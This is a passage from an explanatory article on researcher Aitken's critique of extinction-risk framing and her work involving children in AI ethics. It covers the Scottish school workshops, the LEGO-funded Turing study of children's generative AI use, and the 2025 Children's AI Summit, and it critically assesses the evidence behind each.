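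For each of the four effects, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that better than fear of extinction does. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they already had power and money, and tobacco and energy executives used both to play risks down. Companies also respond to present harms when their brand is at stake, as Google did when it took Gemini's image generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures. Governor Newsom signed California laws against deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

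They judge the argument "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about present harms might spend heavily on removing bias from training data, and someone worried about extinction might think that a waste of money.

The paper argues more convincingly that critics haven't proved their case than that the case is false. It often replies that an effect need not lead to distraction, when Aitken's claim is that it did. It relies on Grunewald for evidence that attention to one risk can increase attention to others, so it adds little independent support. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper accepts that existential risk dominated the British summit and compares this to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. It came out in January 2025, a month before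 Kyle's announcement.

Grunewald came to think that the dispute over distraction was a poor substitute for a debate about the size of the risks. If superintelligence could kill everyone within a few decades, a summit about it is not a distraction, and if the danger is fictional, any time spent on it is too much. The word "distraction" does assume an answer about the size of the risk, but whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms is still a factual question.

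The claim that extinction warnings draw public concern away from present harms is the weakest, at least for Americans. There is only early and indirect evidence against the claim that they divert money. Aitken's criticism is strongest when applied to the government agenda, her main target, and the summit is the clearest example. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes a similar distinction, treating the Zurich result as evidence about individuals that leaves open the questions of funding and regulation. The removal of bias from the institute's remit is a weaker example for her, and anyone who wants to reverse it will have to answer Kyle's arguments about crime and national security.

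## Aitken's research with children and the public

Aitken wants the people affected by AI, and not only companies and their experts, to have a say in how organisations build and use it. She wanted those affected to be at the centre of the 2023 Bletchley summit, and much of her research has been about how to involve them. Some of her earlier attempts to get the public talking about AI took place at an arts festival.

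In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Aitken performed at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe. The Stand's listing for her one-hour show, *Will Killer Robots Save Humanity?* (2022), invited audiences to decide whether killer robots, spying fridges or social media algorithms should worry them most. The show was part of the Cabaret of Dangerous Ideas, a series in which academics present their research and the audience gets half the time for questions.

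Aitken promoted it with an essay, the Scottish AI Alliance's *We Need to Talk*. In the summer of 2022, the press had covered claims that a Google chatbot was sentient, and a chess-playing robot in Russia that had broken a boy's finger. Aitken argued in the essay that stories about sentient AI entrench the idea of superintelligence and direct public concern toward "far-fetched visions" when AI is already changing people's lives. She criticised films and headlines but did not accuse companies of anything. Her view that such stories distract people therefore predates the extinction statement and does not depend on her later account of companies' motives.

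She also described public engagement as a conversation and said that questions from Fringe audiences had led her to rethink parts of her research. Those audiences had paid £11 for a Friday lunchtime event about killer robots and did not represent the public as a whole. Her work with children reached a wider range of people.

### Children as a critical public

Much teaching about AI aims to prepare children for jobs in the field. In *Engaging children with AI ethics*, Aitken and Briggs (2022) argue that children also need to become a "critical public" that can question AI systems and hold their developers to account, and that they can start while still children. They therefore argue that lessons should cover when an organisation should use AI at all and who benefits from it, as well as how it works.

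One of Aitken and Briggs's examples is the 2020 exam scandal. COVID-19 had stopped school exams, and the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers predicted. It used each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school with a weak record could lose marks. It could not adjust grades as much in small classes, which were mostly in private schools. After protests and legal action, pupils got their teachers' grades instead. Pupils could see what the algorithm had done to them without knowing how to write it, and Aitken and Briggs count that sort of experience as expertise.

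They are wary of organisations that consult children mainly to win customers or look ethical, because this can lead to "purely cosmetic forms of engagement". They want children to be able to change the decisions they are consulted on. In earlier interviews by the Turing team, people at 14 British public-sector organisations said they wanted to involve children but didn't know how. One warned that an organisation could easily produce figures showing it had included children, even if the children had never understood what was going on.

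Aitken and Briggs go further and say that nobody can call an AI system ethical if it affects children and their views had no part in its design. Taken literally, this would condemn software that accurately reads children's X-rays if no child had been consulted about its design. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that developers who never think about children will miss dangers to them. When a ten-year-old asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, it suggested a dangerous one from a web page where parents were warning each other about it. If Amazon had talked to a few children, it might have learned that they ask smart speakers for dares.

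### The children's rights approach

Aitken's work with children takes a children's rights approach, based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The Convention covers everyone under 18 and includes rights to protection, education, privacy and play, and a right to be heard on matters that affect them. Under this approach, a government that wanted to protect children by banning chatbots would also have to find out what children thought and what they would lose. Scotland has since made the Convention part of its own law, so public bodies there have legal duties under it.

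In *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing* (2023), Mahomed, Aitken and colleagues used the Convention to compare 13 international frameworks on AI and other data-driven technologies. They defined frameworks broadly to include binding rules, guidelines, reports and concept notes. Every framework mentioned children's rights, but fewer than half covered more than 50% of what the team was looking for. All included the need to protect children from exploitation. They were weaker on children's participation in decisions, where they tended to recommend giving children suitable information about their rights.

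Fewer than half of the frameworks mentioned a child rights impact assessment, a study of how a policy or product would affect children's rights. Only one linked the environmental effects of technology to children's wellbeing, a subject children later raised forcefully in Aitken's workshops. Most also discussed risks more than benefits, although children are generally enthusiastic about technology. The comparison helps identify gaps in what officials have written, but even a framework that mentions every right in the Convention may not change how children are treated.

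### Four Scottish schools

In September 2022, Aitken and her Turing colleagues began visiting primary schools with Children's Parliament, a Scottish children's rights organisation. According to the organisation's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI*, the first stage ended in March 2023 and involved 87 children aged 7 to 11 in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Stirling and Shetland.

Each school had a day of workshops on children's rights and the basics of AI. In one game, the children wrote rules for an imaginary AI cat flap that had to let cats through. The schools then received packs of classroom activities by post. Thirteen children, called Investigators, also joined six 90-minute online sessions and reported what their classmates thought. The adults chose Investigators who were keen on the subject and might benefit from taking part.

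The children knew little about AI at the start. Only 11 said they were confident they knew what it was, and one wondered whether the school bell counted as AI. They learned partly by acting as an AI system. In an activity called the Playground Predictor, they gathered data at their own schools and used it to choose new playground equipment. A ten-year-old in Stirling noticed that older children used the playground more, so the system kept choosing equipment that they wanted, and the younger children had no way to object.

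By the end, the children were asking whether facial recognition could tell identical twins apart and whether companies should collect information about them. Some complained about games that tempt children to spend money. Many liked the idea of AI that protects the environment, but they did not want AI to replace their teachers. One said that robots would already know everything, whereas teachers learn new things from children.

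A ten-year-old also said that "AI could go out of control, which makes me feel unsafe", and then worried about not knowing who was behind the camera in online games. Children's Parliament grouped what it had heard into four themes: education, fairness and bias, safety and security, and the future of AI.

The adults in the workshops taught the children about bias and chose the case studies, which included school assessment, medical diagnosis and police facial recognition, so the results don't show that children care more about bias than about extinction. A class that had discussed machines that deceive their makers might have raised different themes. Workshops like these are good for learning how children reason and what confuses them, but the children's answers depend heavily on what the adults present.

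A larger survey gives another reason for caution. Children's Parliament reported that the children in the workshops were nearly unanimous that they needed to be involved in decisions about AI. But only 32% of the more than 1,200 children it surveyed across Scotland in June 2023 said they would like a say in how the country uses AI, and 36% were unsure, according to its web page *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I*. The organisation thinks better education would help children take part, and 57% of those surveyed said they knew only a bit about AI. It may be right, but months with friendly adults who keep telling children their views matter may also teach them to say so. Asking the same question before and after the workshops, and in a similar class that had none, would help to tell these explanations apart.

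### What came of the Scottish project

The project ran until 2025 and involved 140 children. In the second stage, each class spent a day with an organisation using AI, such as a health service team working on diagnostic tools, and another day making art about it. The final report, Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026), lists the 12 "calls to action" the children took to Scottish Government officials and others in June 2024. The children wanted schools to teach about AI and teachers to have support in using it. They also said companies should not train AI on children's data without asking the children.

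The clearest results are in education. Children's Parliament produced six lesson plans, which were downloaded 4,722 times in their first six months. It also joined a group writing a framework for teaching about AI in Scottish schools. Judy Robertson, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, credits the organisation with putting children's rights "at the very centre" of that framework. In early 2026 the Scottish Government was about to publish guidance for teachers. One line in it closely follows one of the children's demands, that AI should support teachers and not replace them. In Glasgow, medical researchers who had worked with one of the classes began recruiting children and families to advise on research at the city's children's hospital.

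The project had a fair amount of influence for one involving a few school classes, but most of the evidence comes from the organisation that ran it, and both Robertson's research centre and the Glasgow team were partners. Downloads also don't show how many teachers gave the lessons or what their pupils learned.

### The study paid for by LEGO

In autumn 2024 the Alan Turing Institute began a study of children and generative AI, funded by the LEGO Group. The institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025) summarises the results. The researchers organised them around UNICEF's Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children (RITEC) framework, which sets out eight factors in how digital technology can support a child's wellbeing, including creativity and identity. The LEGO Foundation had funded the development of RITEC.

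Another Turing team, which did not include Aitken, wrote the survey report *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2025). In November 2024 the polling company YouGov questioned 780 British children aged 8 to 12 and their parents. It found that 22% of the children had used generative AI, most often ChatGPT.

The share was 52% in private schools and 18% in state schools. Only 76 of the children went to private schools, so the 52% figure could easily be off by ten points either way, but an error of that size would not explain the gap. Latham and Montacute (2025) found a similar divide among teachers in *Artificial advantage*, a research brief for the education charity the Sutton Trust. About 45% of teachers in private schools had received formal AI training, compared with 21% in state schools.

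Among children who used generative AI, 39% of those with additional learning needs had asked it for advice on something personal, compared with 16% of other children, and 37% had chatted with it for company, compared with 22%. Only 170 children in the survey used generative AI, so the figures for those with additional learning needs come from a few dozen children at most.

Parents worried most that their children would see something inappropriate (82%) and least that they would cheat at school (41%). But in a separate survey of 1,001 teachers, 57% of those who knew their pupils used AI for schoolwork said pupils were handing in AI-generated work as their own. Some of the teachers taught pupils as old as 16, so the two groups were partly thinking of different children. Hashem and colleagues also acknowledge that the teachers, recruited through an online platform, were not fully representative.

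For the other half of the study, the Turing and Children's Parliament ran three days of workshops with 40 children aged 9 to 11 at a state school in Edinburgh and another in Dundee. *Impacts of GenAI on Kids* (2025), a set of slides from the Asian policy research group LIRNEasia, reports that the researchers brought their own laptop, internet connection, printer and new art materials because the schools had different resources. After a demonstration and a prompt-writing challenge, the children could use generative AI, ordinary art materials or both.

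The children strongly preferred the art materials. Digital Watch's *WS #376 Elevating Childrens Voices in AI Design* (2025), a record of a conference session where Aitken presented the findings, reports children saying that "art is actually real" and that they could not say the same of a picture made by a computer. But one child, quoted in Children's Parliament's *Generative A.I Use and Children's Rights* (2025), thought the idea was still yours and that AI "just took it out your head".

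This finding is convenient for LEGO, which sells physical toys. Nothing suggests that the company influenced it, and children in any classroom might prefer brand-new art supplies to a borrowed laptop. But Aitken often asks who benefits from a claim about AI, and it is reasonable to ask the same about research she worked on. The survey report discloses that Turing researchers wrote the questions for children and parents, the LEGO Group and YouGov commented on them, and YouGov did the fieldwork. LEGO is not one of the AI laboratories that Aitken criticises, but it also sponsored the conference session, and one of its representatives moderated it.

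Children of colour were often frustrated or upset when the tools made pictures that didn't look like them, and children who felt the results didn't reflect them were less keen to use AI again. Others chose not to use AI after learning how much energy and water it uses. Simple prompts occasionally produced inappropriate material, which the researchers kept from the children under their safeguarding rules.

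In the surveys, people who had used generative AI more tended to like it more, whereas many children in the workshops liked it less after trying it. Both can be true, because people who enjoy a tool keep using it. Those who try it once and dislike it never become experienced users, but the workshops included them. The workshops also took place in Scotland, where only 4 of the 61 children in the YouGov survey had used generative AI, and many of the 40 children in the workshops were learning about it for the first time from adults who also explained its faults. The workshops therefore show that unrepresentative pictures can put a child off AI, but not how often this happens.

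The Alan Turing Institute recommends that governments consult children on AI policy, that schools teach about bias and environmental costs, and that developers report those costs in terms a child can understand. It also wants developers to consider children even when a product is meant for adults. The survey supports this last recommendation. The children surveyed were all 12 or younger, but 58% of those who used generative AI used ChatGPT, for which OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13, according to The Independent.

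The institute also recommends government support for bringing suitable AI tools into state schools, to close the gap with private schools. This is harder to reconcile with its other recommendations, because it also says that existing tools were not made with children in mind and can show them harmful material. The recommendation therefore depends on which tools count as suitable, and the institute proposes guidance or certification to identify those that are safe for classrooms.

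There is little sign so far that the study has changed any product. OpenAI now estimates users' ages, applies stricter settings when it thinks someone is under 18, and offers parental controls, but nothing connects these measures to the workshops.

### The children's summit and work since 2025

On 4 February 2025 the Turing and Queen Mary University of London held a Children's AI Summit for more than 100 people aged 8 to 18. According to the university's *Queen Mary University host world's first Children's AI summit* (2025), the participants worried about privacy and isolation and were most excited about using AI for the environment and scientific discoveries. They produced a manifesto for the international AI summit in Paris the following week. The children's summit was an official side event of the Paris summit, but children had no place in the negotiations between governments. The LEGO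 Group was again among the supporters.

Aitken thinks AI would still need regulation even if children were well informed about it. Digital Watch reports that at the conference session that June, she said developers and policymakers should make AI systems safe instead of leaving children to police their own use. In April 2026 she told The Independent that AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, were "an area of big concern" because casual use can turn into dependency. She also saw "really exciting possibilities" for AI that adapts lessons to different learners.

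Our AI Collective, Aitken's company with Steph Wright, extends the idea of a critical public to adults. Mapping the Arts and Humanities lists "critical AI literacy" as one of the company's four strands of work. Wright had been a partner in the schools project as head of the Scottish AI Alliance.

Children's use of AI has probably grown a good deal since the Turing's survey. *AI in schools workshop* (Pote, 2026) cites a 2025 figure from the media regulator Ofcom that half of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI tools. *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries, about seven in ten of whom use generative AI, according to The Independent. Both surveys included teenagers, so neither figure is directly comparable with the Turing's 22%.

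The growth also complicates one of the Turing's more hopeful conclusions, that children who understand AI can make informed choices about when to use it. Companies now build AI into search engines, messaging services and social media, and children often use it without choosing to. A child who has stopped using AI because of the water it uses may still see an AI answer at the top of a search page.
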